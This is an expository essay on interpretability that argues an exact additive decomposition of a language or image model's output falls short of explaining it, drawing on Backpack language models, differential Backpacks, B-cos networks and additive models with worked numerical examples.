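# Why an exact additive decomposition of a model's output does not guarantee understanding

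## Additive decompositions and what exactness means

An additive decomposition writes a model's output score as a sum of contributions, one from each of several parts. An ordinary neural network offers no obvious sum of this kind in terms a person would recognise, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how models arrive at their outputs, usually estimate after training how much each piece of the input mattered. A few groups have instead designed models whose scores are such sums from the start. Backpack language models add up fixed vectors that belong to the words of a text, B-cos models add up contributions from individual pieces of the input, and Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, adds up contributions from labelled concepts. With any of these models, a person can add up the parts and get the model's own score. It is much less clear whether that person then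 understands the score, and researchers disagree about what else an explanation needs.

### From text to logits

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". (Real models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words.)

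The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, a stack of blocks then processes these vectors. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on how Transformers work internally, describes how each block takes its input from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its result back. The stack's final output is the hidden state $h$, the only vector the model uses to score the next word.

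Each word $y$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, $W_y$. The raw score for $y$, called its logit, is the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

$$\ell_y = h \cdot W_y$$

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to 1. On a logarithmic scale, this subtracts the same number from every logit. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) concludes that the differences between logits are the thing to study, because they equal the differences between log-probabilities. In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The logit for "all" must be about 0.29 higher, because ln(0.44/0.33) is about 0.29, but the logits themselves could be 2.29 and 2, or 100.29 and 100.

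### When a sum is exact

Exact decompositions exist because the dot product is linear: the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Suppose a model builds its hidden state by scaling $n$ vectors and adding them, $h = a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_n v_n$. Then

$$\ell_y = a_1 (v_1 \cdot W_y) + \dots + a_n (v_n \cdot W_y).$$

Each $v_i$ belongs to a component, which might be a word sense, an input token or a concept. The component's weight, $a_i$, is usually recomputed for each text. The product $v_i \cdot W_y$ is the component's effect on the logit for $y$. If neither vector depends on the text, this effect is constant and can be computed in advance. Multiplying the effect by the weight gives the component's contribution to the logit.

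The components often do not make up the whole of $h$, and the part of the logit that belongs to no component is called the residual (unrelated to the residual stream). In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling-8B, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write the logit as the sum of the concept contributions plus a residual $\rho(y)$. A decomposition is exact when its terms, including the residual, add up to the model's own logit with no approximation error.

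A residual term makes it easy for a decomposition to be exact. If one named component contributes 0.1 to a logit of 3.2 and the residual contains the other 3.1, the sum is exact. Madsen and colleagues therefore also ask for "coverage", which requires the named variables to account for at least a set fraction of the prediction and the developer to report the residual openly.

An ordinary Transformer almost has the additive form, since its blocks all add into one stream, but a normalisation step between the stream and the logits rescales the stream to a standard size. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) factors out the rescaling as a scale $s$ and writes the logits as a sum over layers, with each layer's output multiplied by $s$. The equation is correct, but $s$ depends on the whole stream and therefore on every term. For this reason, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal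 Retrieval Heads* (2026) states that no single term's contribution is additively separable.

A two-dimensional example shows how both can be right. A first block adds (3, 4) to an empty stream, the normalisation divides by the stream's length, and the logit is the first entry of the result. The length is 5, so the logit is 3/5, or 0.6. A second block then adds (3, 4) again. The stream is now (6, 8) and its length is 10, so the logit is still 0.6. An exact decomposition of the final logit credits each block with 0.3, although the second block did not change the logit. *READ* (2026), a paper on attributing the outputs of video models, addresses this problem in real networks, where the straightforward exact sum also credits tokens that only rescale the stream and leave the logit unchanged. Over the range of logits in the study, the part of the readout direction to which the logit is insensitive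 made up 32–44% of the whole.

Exactness therefore means that the parts add up to the total, but it doesn't establish how the output would change if one part were removed. Some designs make that effect easier to determine. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that sends its weighted sum directly to the logits, without rescaling it first.

Parts of a Transformer are commonly credited with shares of a logit. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that even when these shares sum exactly to the logit, they do not add up to the probability. With the other logits held fixed, adding 1 to a word's logit raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raises the probability of a word already at 0.990 only to 0.996. *IG-Lens* instead divides the probability exactly by integrating through the softmax.

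### Exactness, use, meaning and prediction

Someone who calls a decomposition an explanation may mean any of four things: the sum is exact, its terms are quantities the model uses in its computation, the terms are meaningful to humans, or a person can predict the model's behavior from them. None of these properties guarantees the next, though it is easy to assume that it does.

An exact decomposition need not consist of quantities the model uses. For example, a logit of 3.2 for a two-word text can be split by crediting each word with 1.6. The sum is exact, but the same recipe works for any model, and no model needs to have computed either 1.6. Madsen and colleagues exclude such decompositions with a condition they call nativeness, which requires the credited variables to be part of the computation that produces the logit. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same boundary in *Towards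 Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of models with built-in interpretability. They count a method as intrinsic if its components lie on the critical computation path, so that changing a component directly changes the output.

A term can pass that test and still mean nothing to people, because it may be a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions that no one has a word for. Madsen and colleagues treat interpretation as a separate condition, which requires the human description of a variable to match what the variable encodes. Gao and colleagues also warn that structural properties such as sparsity, where only a few parts are active at a time, do not guarantee clear meaning.

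Prediction is harder to define because it comes in different strengths. Madsen and colleagues require agreement, meaning that the attribution scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how far the logit moves when someone edits a component or masks a token. This tests only the numerical effect of a specified edit, and they state that they do not claim the entire model is understandable to humans.

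*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes an older, stronger notion called simulatability. The paper questions the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, and it does so by dividing transparency into parts. Simulatability is the part that concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton also notes that a large model may need little computation for each prediction. A decision tree, for example, may have an enormous number of nodes while any single prediction follows one short path from root to leaf.

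Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node of a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". People often forget that the requirement covers inputs, so a model with anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, however simple the formula that joins them. A third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably converges to a unique solution.

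Meaningful inputs do not guarantee understanding either. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A clinician who knows what "vaccination" means could therefore still misread its coefficient.

On this account, a linear model can lose either kind of transparency even though its sum remains exact for every prediction. Nobody can simulate it if it has too many inputs, or decompose it if those inputs are opaque. Lipton even suggests that a compact neural network might be more transparent than a linear model with enough dimensions.

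### Linear, additive and input-weighted models

Still, there are good reasons why people reach for the linear model as the picture of an understandable one. Its form is

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_n x_n,$$

with weights $\theta_i$ that stay the same for every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three grounds for calling it interpretable: the inputs are tied to observations, each parameter gives the signed contribution of its input, and the terms add without mixing one input's influence with another's. There is a further benefit in practice. Whoever learns $\theta_3$ from one case knows it for all cases.

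A generalized additive model keeps the separation between inputs and gives up the straight lines:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_K(x_K).$$

Each shape function $f_i$ can be curved or discontinuous, but it takes only one input. The link function $g$ relates the sum to the quantity of interest, much as softmax relates logits to probabilities. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) learn each shape function with a separate neural network. In their credit-scoring model, a given length of credit history adds the same amount to the sum for every applicant, regardless of the other inputs. Plots of these functions therefore give what they call an exact description of how the model computes a prediction, and with few inputs all the plots fit on a page. They concede in a footnote, following Lipton, that such models are interpretable only if their features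 are.

Even in this favourable setting, the total does not determine the parts. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, observe that adding a constant to $f_1$ and subtracting it from $f_2$ yields a different decomposition of the same function. Agarwal and colleagues resolve this by convention, centring each shape function on zero. Correlated inputs are a worse problem. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which three variables, X1, X5 and X6, directly determined the target. Replacing X5 with X3 as a model input raised the error only from 0.528 to 0.539, because X5 was roughly the square of X3. Each decomposition is exact for its own model, but someone using them to learn which variables matter in the data would get two different answers.

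The same separation is possible for text, though only at the level of whole sections or similar parts. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) describes a classifier that runs each part of a document separately through a shared language model and averages the resulting class scores, so one part's contribution cannot depend on the others. Because a full language model processes each part, the sum shows which parts contributed to the result but doesn't explain how the model computed their scores from the text.

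At the level of single words, separation costs too much. What "bank" should do to the next word depends on its neighbours, and Hewitt and colleagues expect that a language model without context-dependent weights would not be expressive enough. This leads to the input-weighted sum:

$$f(x) = \theta_1(x)\,x_1 + \dots + \theta_n(x)\,x_n.$$

This form looks like the linear model and is just as exact for any one input. But every weight is now a function of the whole input, and a deep network may compute that function. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who introduce this form, remark that without further constraints it is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network. They therefore train the weights to change slowly between similar inputs, so that the model behaves locally like a linear one.

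The weights in a Backpack also depend on the input, which is why Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not generalized additive models. Each weight is multiplied by the component's effect per unit of weight, which stays constant across inputs. Someone who has studied one prediction can therefore reuse the effects on the next text, but they need to run the network again to get the weights.

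### The "savings bank" example

In an invented example, the text so far is "savings bank", and the score to decompose is the logit for "loan" as the next word. As in a Backpack, each word has fixed vectors called senses, in this case two. A network uses the whole text to compute a weight for each sense of each word. The weights are never negative, and for a given sense number they add up to 1 across the text.

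| Component | Weight | Fixed effect on "loan" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "savings", sense 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| "bank", sense 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| "savings", sense 2 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| "bank", sense 2 | 0.3 | −3 | −0.9 |
| Logit for "loan" | | | 3.2 |

The four contributions sum to the logit with no residual or rounding, and they are the quantities the model adds together. By the definitions above, the decomposition is therefore exact and its terms are in use. The largest term, sense 1 of "bank", is greater than the total. Deleting it while keeping the other weights fixed lowers the logit to −0.8.

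The table also gives no reason for the weight of 0.8. In a different two-word text, "bank" could add anything from −3 to 5 to the logit for "loan", even with its fixed effects unchanged. The label "sense 1" is only an index. The table also omits the logit for "account". Sense 1 of "bank" might add just as much to that logit, in which case it would not favour "loan" over "account". What does a person who has read the four contributions know about why the model gave "loan" a score of 3.2?

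## The view that exact sums over fixed word components explain predictions

*Backpack Language Models* partly answers that question. A person who has read the table knows how sense 1 of "bank" affected the logit for "loan" in this text and how it will affect that logit in any other text, because the sense's vector never changes and only its weight does. On this view, a sum explains a prediction when its parts are fixed objects that people can examine once and recognise wherever they recur.

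Hewitt and colleagues start with the example of a language model that, given "The CEO believes that", rates "he" as more likely than "she" to come next. The bias seems to come from the word "CEO", since replacing it with "nurse" reverses the ranking. An engineer would like to correct "CEO" once for every sentence that contains it. This is difficult in a Transformer because it mixes the vector for "CEO" with the rest of the text through many nonlinear steps before it produces any logits, so an edit that works in one sentence may have quite different effects in another.

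### Sense vectors and their weights

A Backpack has two parts, whose outputs are combined only in the final sum. One part works like a dictionary, giving each token $x$ in the vocabulary $k$ sense vectors, $C(x)_1, \dots, C(x)_k$, that depend only on the token. Most of the 2023 models have 16 senses per token and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for a total of about 800,000 sense vectors. During training, a small feed-forward network generates these vectors from each token's embedding (its ordinary input vector), because learning each one separately would take too many parameters. After training, a lookup table can replace the network.

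The other part is the contextualization network, which reads the text so far and computes the weights. Hewitt and colleagues use a Transformer, though other sequence models would also fit the design. On top of the Transformer sits one attention head for each sense number. When the model is predicting what follows position $i$, head $\ell$ gives every earlier token $j$ (and token $i$ itself) a score $s_{\ell ij}$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

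$$\alpha_{\ell ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{\ell ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{\ell im})}.$$

The softmax ensures that the weights for each sense number are never negative and add up to 1. A model with 16 senses therefore has 16 separate sets of weights at every step, each adding up to 1. In the "savings bank" example, a weight of 0.8 on sense 1 of "bank" leaves exactly 0.2 for sense 1 of "savings" and does not affect the weights for sense 2.

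The model then adds everything up and applies a linear map:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad \text{logits}_i = E^\top o_i.$$

The matrix $E$ contains one vector for each word in the vocabulary, written $W_y$ in the earlier formulas. Leaving out the usual normalisation step keeps this last stage linear. However, Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, found their Backpack harder to train stably than a Transformer and attributed this to the missing normalisation.

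The name Backpack is a play on "bag of words", an old term for models that ignore word order. Word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, has a variant that predicts a missing word from the plain average of its $n$ neighbours' vectors. That variant is a Backpack with one sense per word and every weight equal to $1/n$. The newer design keeps the sum but uses a Transformer to set the weights, so word order matters.

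### What stays the same in every context

Sun and Hewitt set out the guarantee most clearly. By linearity, the contribution of one sense to all the logits at once is

$$\alpha_{\ell ij}\, E^\top C(x_j)_\ell.$$

The second factor is a list of scores, one for each word in the vocabulary, and it depends only on the token $x_j$. They call this list the meaning, or use, of the sense. The context determines only the sense's importance, through $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ is never negative, a sense that favours one word over another in some text never favours the second over the first in a different text.

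Suppose sense 1 of "bank" has an effect of 5 on "loan", as before, and an effect of 2 on "river". At a weight of 0.8, it adds 4.0 and 1.6 to the two logits. The difference of 2.4 multiplies the odds of "loan" against "river" by about 11. In another text the weight might be 0.1. The sense would then add 0.5 and 0.2, and the difference of 0.3 would multiply the odds by only about 1.35. The sense favors "loan" much less strongly in the second text, but it still favors it, and its contributions to the two logits are still in the ratio 5 to 2.

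This makes the effects of edits unusually predictable. The contextualization network computes its weights from the text without using the sense vectors, so changing a sense vector does not change the weights for that text. If an engineer halves sense 1 of "bank", its contribution halves in every text that contains the word, and no other contribution changes. This guarantee applies only to the contributions, because the top-ranked word still depends on all the other terms in the sum.

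### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

It wasn't obvious that so constrained a model could handle language at all. Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes on about 50 billion tokens of web text and paired each with a Transformer the size of its contextualization network. The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters. Of these, 124 million computed the weights, and nearly all the others produced the sense vectors. It reached a perplexity of 20.1 on held-out text, against 20.2 for the 124-million-parameter Transformer. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token. A value of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens, so lower is better.)

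The Backpack scored higher than the model it was compared with on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage (37.5% correct against 34.9%). It scored lower on BLiMP, a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%), and took about 1.4 times as long to run. In shorter training runs of a mid-sized model, using 16 senses per token instead of one improved perplexity from 38.6 to 26.0.

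Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether the vectors contain information about words that people would recognise. The standard tests compare the similarity of two words' vectors with human ratings of how similar or related the words are. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-J is a Transformer with 6 billion parameters. The last column gives the best result from systems built for the task.

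| Test | Best Backpack measure | GPT-J embeddings | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 (similarity) | 0.540 | 0.492 | 0.605 |
| SimVerb-3500 (verb similarity) | 0.502 | 0.374 | 0.528 |
| RG-65 (relatedness) | 0.754 | 0.766 | 0.835 |
| WordSim-353 (relatedness) | 0.749 | 0.673 | 0.807 |

The scores are good for such a small model, though the first column shows the best result from three ways of comparing senses. But they measure only the dictionary, and a model could have a good dictionary and still make predictions nobody can follow. The experiments on control are more relevant to whether the sums explain predictions.

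While inspecting the vectors, Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns expresses a gender stereotype through pronouns. For "nurse", it raises the logit for "She" and lowers the logits for "himself" and "his". They put about 40 such nouns into 13 sentence openings, such as "My CEO said that", and divided the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other. An unbiased model would average 1. The Backpack averaged 4.34, and 2.88 after they set sense 10 of the noun to zero. When they instead used a separate set of sentences to learn how much to reduce the sense for each noun, the ratio fell to 2.16, which is 65% of the way from 4.34 to 1. The comparable edit to the Transformer, removing a "he minus she" direction from the noun's embedding, lowered its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

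Editing each noun once therefore reduced the bias across sentences, as expected from the guarantee. But the bias ratio remained above 2, so sense 10 can't have been the only source of the bias. The Backpack was less biased than the Transformer even before the edit, and Hewitt and colleagues have no strong hypothesis about why.

They also tried to edit facts. To make the model associate the MacBook with HP, they removed the part of each "MacBook" sense vector that pointed towards "Apple" and added a corresponding amount of "HP". Each sense changed in proportion to how strongly it had predicted "Apple", so senses unrelated to Apple stayed as they were. One continuation from the edited model included the phrase "a 15-year flood of HP available laptops". This is a nice demonstration, but the evidence is a few samples.

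To control the topic of generated text, Hewitt and colleagues increased the weights of senses related to a chosen topic. At a medium setting, a classifier labeled 24.3% of the texts as on topic, compared with 7.4% before the change. PPLM, a slower method that steers a Transformer with gradients, achieved a similar 23.9%, but its text scored lower on an automatic measure of similarity to human writing (0.81 against 0.90).

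A year later, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*. They gave a model one simple statement of a fact, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and then tested it on longer and more natural passages that required the same fact. Other datasets covered stereotypes and difficult grammar. To limit side effects, they required the model's average loss on general text to stay close to its original value, within one part in 100,000 in the strictest case. Fine-tuning about 10 of the 800,000 sense vectors for each example improved the success rate by 4.8%, while the next best fine-tuning method improved it by 0.3%.

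The improvement carried over to GPT-J, which has no sense vectors. The researchers computed how the edits changed the small Backpack's logits and added that change to GPT-J's logits. Under the strictest limit on side effects, this improved GPT-J's success rate by 4.1%, compared with 1.0% from fine-tuning GPT-J directly.

Sun and Hewitt's Chinese model, which treats every character as a token, had more mixed results. Its perplexity was slightly worse than its partner Transformer's (9.18 against 8.87). Removing sense 15 of the character for "arms" cut the pronoun ratio for "soldier", a word that contains the character, from 58.13 to 21.34. Turning down sense 3 reduced the bias of "police", but the same edit did not work for other words. Sun and Hewitt suspect that information about gender is spread over several senses. The guarantee fixes the effect of each vector, but training may still spread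 what an engineer wants to change over several vectors.

### Signed weights and the cost of a linear output

The fixed budgets create another problem. In the "savings bank" example, sense 2 of both words lowers the logit for "loan", with effects of −1 and −3. The network must divide the whole budget for sense 2 between these two vectors, so it cannot ignore sense 2 or reverse its effect. However the network divides the weight, sense 2 lowers the logit by at least 1.

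Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, remove this restriction. Their design computes two softmax maps for each sense and subtracts one from the other:

$$A^\ell = \text{softmax}(S_1^\ell) - \lambda_\ell\, \text{softmax}(S_2^\ell).$$

Here $S_1^\ell$ and $S_2^\ell$ are separate sets of attention scores, and the model learns the factor $\lambda_\ell$ during training. The weights of a sense now add to $1 - \lambda_\ell$, and any of them can be negative. Suppose the first map gives sense 2 of "savings" and "bank" the old weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the second map gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and $\lambda_\ell$ is 0.5. The new weights are 0.6 and −0.1, so sense 2 of "savings" contributes −0.6 to the logit for "loan" and sense 2 of "bank" contributes +0.3. The total logit rises from 3.2 to 4.5.

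The sum is still exact and the sense vectors are still fixed, but the change removes the guarantee that a sense always favours the same words, since a negative weight reverses its effect. Skianis and colleagues consider this loss acceptable. They argue that the original design combined two separate properties, a linear output and non-negative weights, and that the linear output "carries the interpretability" while the non-negative weights merely restrict the model.

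The main comparison uses models of about 70 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. The original Backpack reached a perplexity of 24.60, the differential Backpack 23.52 and a Transformer 21.09. Signed weights therefore closed 31% of the gap between the original Backpack and the Transformer. The differential Backpack also beat the original in larger models, but its advantage shrank from 4.4% at 70 million parameters to 2.5% at 350 million, where the original reached 20.48, the differential Backpack 19.96 and the Transformer 18.02.

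In 2023 the Backpack matched its Transformer. Much of the difference between that result and the 3.5-point gap comes from which Transformer each study used for comparison. Hewitt and colleagues compared each Backpack with a Transformer the size of its contextualization network and counted the sense vectors as extra parameters. Skianis and colleagues gave both models the same total number of parameters, which allowed 14 layers in the Transformer but only 8 in the Backpack, because the dictionary uses the rest of the Backpack's parameters.

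To find out how much of the gap comes from the linear output itself, they trained a series of models that differ only in how they combine the senses. The last column below gives the relative error of the summed contributions against the model's own logits. Values near zero mean the decomposition is exact.

| How the model combines senses | Perplexity | Error of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a single token for each sense | 31.58 | 0.0000002 |
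| Unconstrained weights | 26.67 | 0.000002 |
| Signed weights from one map | 24.72 | 0.0000004 |
| Softmax weights (original Backpack) | 24.60 | 0.0000005 |
| Difference of two softmax maps | 23.52 | 0.0000006 |
| Difference of two maps, then a nonlinear layer | 23.09 | 0.66 |
| Transformer with 8 layers | 23.38 | – |
| Transformer with 14 layers | 21.09 | – |

Adding a nonlinear layer after the sum improved perplexity by only 0.43, which is 18% of the differential Backpack's remaining gap to the larger Transformer, and the contributions no longer summed to anything close to the logits. Most of the gap comes from depth, since a Transformer with the Backpack's 8 layers had a perplexity of 23.38, just 0.14 better than the differential Backpack. The model with unconstrained weights was worse than the original.

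This result is the best evidence against the worry, raised in Gao and colleagues' survey, that adding up fixed vectors may limit what a model can express. But the test used a single extra layer, which is only one way of making the output nonlinear, and the series covers only the smallest model size. Developers also can't easily convert an existing model to the linear form. Cruz and Aji (2026) converted a pretrained Transformer into a Backpack in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, and its perplexity rose from 25.1 to at least 196.

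The measured gains support signed weights better than the mathematical argument does. With non-negative weights, the output for each sense is a weighted average of the vectors in the text, so it always lies between them. Signed weights can reach a point such as $1.5u - 0.5v$, which lies past $u$ on the line from $v$. Skianis and colleagues prove that a Backpack with one sense per token must make an error on such targets, and that a differential Backpack with a large enough $\lambda$ need not. But a Backpack with several senses per token can approximate subtraction without signed weights, because the senses can cancel one another. On an artificial task of this kind, the original design's squared error fell from 0.275 with one sense to 0.002 with 16. In real language models, signed weights helped most at 16 senses, where by this argument they should hardly help.

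The linear output plausibly reduces performance so little because the contextualization network, itself a nonlinear Transformer, performs the difficult computation. Skianis and colleagues accept this, writing that exact attribution requires a linear output over a fixed set of vectors that people can inspect, and requires nothing of how the model computes the weights. A critic could object that exact attribution can therefore leave the computation of the weights unexplained.

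### Guarantees without inherent interpretability

Hewitt and colleagues, who designed Backpacks, claim less for the linear output than their successors do. They ask whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable and answer, "No, but we believe no architecture is." In their view, an architecture provides tools that may or may not suit a given purpose. They care about the "mechanistic guarantees" that Backpacks offer, and add that the value of these guarantees depends on how well the learned senses have specialised for the kind of control someone wants.

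They are equally careful about interpreting the vectors. Researchers usually inspect a sense by listing its highest-scoring words, but every sense scores all 50,257 tokens, so a short list shows only a small part of its effect. The senses capture how a word helps predict other words, not its dictionary meanings.

Hewitt and colleagues also do not know whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers. One possibility they raise is that, given enough linearly independent sense vectors, a sufficiently complex contextualization network could use them as an arbitrary basis for constructing its output. The largest 2023 model represents text in 768 dimensions, so 48 different tokens with 16 senses each supply enough vectors for a basis if those vectors are linearly independent. The weights must be non-negative, which limits the outputs the network can produce this way. Still, the more freely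 the network used the senses as coordinates, the less a reader could learn from any single contribution, even though the sum would remain exact.

Hewitt makes the positive claim most fully in his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (2024), where he describes one form of understanding as the ability to repair. His example is a fault that made Intel's Pentium processors in the 1990s give wrong answers to certain divisions. Engineers traced the error to one incorrectly written component and corrected it in later chips without disturbing the rest of the processor. When Microsoft's Sydney chatbot declared its love for a journalist in a long conversation, there was no such component to find. Microsoft could retrain the model, but could not be sure that this would fix the problem or leave everything else intact.

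Sense vectors are meant to be the kind of components the Pentium engineers had. Hewitt compares them to knobs because context changes how much the model uses a sense, but not how that use affects the output. A good repair must change only the intended behaviour, and he regards the 2023 experiments as no more than proofs of concept for such repairs.

The differential Backpack does reasonably well by this standard, even without the sign guarantee. For each of 20 profession nouns, Skianis and colleagues calculated which sense did most to separate "he" from "she", then forced that sense's weights to be negative. At 170 million parameters, this reduced gender bias by 39.7%, compared with 31.4% for the same edit to an original Backpack, and changed the probabilities of other words about a third as much. But at 70 million parameters the original design gave the better trade-off, and they have no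 explanation for the reversal.

Engineers can also repair a model without understanding it, as Hewitt acknowledges. In the tests on ordinary Transformers, LoRA, a general-purpose fine-tuning method, made more precise changes than MEMIT, a method designed for targeted edits. An engineer with such a result knows that the method works but not why, which Hewitt compares to learning from an infallible oracle that a famous conjecture is true without seeing the proof.

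## The view that the weights must also align with the input

Backpack models fix the effect of each component and use a Transformer to compute the weights. B-cos researchers focus more on the weights. They consider an exact sum easy to produce but often unreadable, and think it explains a decision only if its weights resemble the input features that matter for that decision.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, begin with ordinary image classifiers. Many of these use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any single input, each ReLU therefore multiplies its number by either 1 or 0. Once those ones and zeros are known, only a chain of matrix multiplications remains, and the chain collapses into one matrix. If the network has no bias terms (constants that a layer adds whatever the input), its output is

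$$f(x) = W(x)\,x.$$

The matrix depends on $x$ because different inputs switch off different ReLUs. Functions of this form are called dynamic linear. Entry $i$ of the input contributes $W(x)_{yi}\,x_i$ to the logit for class $y$, and these contributions sum exactly to the logit. The network has this property without being designed for it. But as Böhle and colleagues point out, people can seldom make sense of these matrices, which also do poorly on quantitative tests of interpretability.

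One reason for this view is that a model can give weight to one input only to cancel part of another. Suppose the first input measures a signal plus some background, and the second measures the background alone. A linear classifier can recover the signal with the weights (1, −1). With a signal of 1 and a background of 2, the input is (3, 2) and the logit is 3 − 2 = 1. The sum is exact and the model uses both terms, but the second input contributes −2 even though it carries no information about the class. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, cite the same problem in photographs, where a linear classifier's weights may not match the object because they also have to account for the background.

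### The B-cos unit

An ordinary unit in a network computes the dot product of a weight vector $w$ and its input, which equals $\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x, w)$. The output can be large just because $w$ is long, even if $w$ points in quite a different direction from $x$. A B-cos unit first rescales the weight vector to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and then shrinks the product according to the angle:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat{w} \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}.$$

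The designer chooses the number $B$. At $B = 1$ the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear.

If a unit has input $x = (3, 4)$, weights $w = (1, 0)$ and $B = 2$, the dot product is 3, the length of $x$ is 5 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. This is equivalent to taking the dot product of the input with (0.6, 0), the unit's dynamic weight for this input. The two input components contribute 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0 × 4 = 0.

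A unit with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ points exactly along $x$. Its cosine is 1, its output is 5, and its contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. No unit can give a larger output on this input, because the size of the output is $\|x\|\,|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^B$, which cannot exceed the length of $x$. The badly aligned unit reaches 60% of that maximum at $B = 1$, 36% at $B = 2$ and 28% at $B = 2.5$. The cancelling classifier, with its weights rescaled to length 1, outputs only 0.14 on (3, 2) at $B = 2$, where the maximum is 3.6.

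The bound matters because Böhle and colleagues train their networks with binary cross-entropy. The usual softmax loss depends only on differences between logits, whereas binary cross-entropy treats each class separately and is low only when the logit for the right class is high and the others are low. A network of bounded units can produce its largest possible output only if every unit reaches its own bound, so training that raises a logit also turns the weights towards patterns in the images of that class. They call this alignment pressure, and a larger $B$ increases it.

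In a toy problem with two clusters of points, one cluster stayed in place while the other moved. The best weight vector for a linear classifier changed with the position of the second cluster, but at high $B$ the best vector pointed at the first cluster wherever the second one was. Real networks have to keep the outputs for wrong classes low as well as those for right classes high, so the bound does not guarantee alignment in practice. Alignment is a tendency that has to be checked.

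### Multiplying the layers together

A layer of B-cos units has one dynamic weight vector per unit, and these form the rows of a matrix. The next layer has its own matrix, computed from the first layer's output. With $a_1 = x$ and $a_j$ as the input to layer $j$, the whole network is

$$f(x) = \tilde{W}_L(a_L) \cdots \tilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\tilde{W}_1(a_1)\,x = W(x)\,x.$$

The two units from the example can form one layer, whose output is (1.8, 5) and whose matrix has the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A second layer has a single unit, $w = (0, 1)$. The cosine between $w$ and (1.8, 5) is 0.94, so the output is 5 × 0.94 = 4.70 and the dynamic weight is (0, 0.94). Multiplying that by the first matrix gives (0.56, 0.75) as the weights on the original input. The contributions are 1.69 and 3.01, which add up to 4.70. These weights hold only for this input, since a different $x$ would change the cosines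 in both layers.

Bias terms would make the sum incomplete, because the output would become $W(x)x + b(x)$ and $b(x)$ cannot be assigned to any part of the image. When Böhle and colleagues left biases in small image classifiers, $b(x)$ accounted for most of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes in some of them. They therefore remove the biases from every layer, including the normalisation layers. The Vision Transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, still has a similar problem. It adds a learned vector to each patch to mark its position, and a sum over the image content alone leaves out what those vectors contribute. These sums are therefore incomplete by the strict definition, though Böhle and colleagues found that this did not harm the explanations in practice.

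### Evidence from images

The cleanest test of this view varies only the alignment and keeps the decomposition exact. Böhle and colleagues trained one network design with values of $B$ from 1 to 2.5 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At $B = 1$ the network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, and $W(x)x$ is exact at every value of $B$. As $B$ rose, the displayed weights for "horse" and "car" came to resemble the horse and the car, and the contributions were more reliably located in the correct region. Accuracy was 93.5% at $B = 1$, 93.8% at 1.25 and 92.4% at 2.5.

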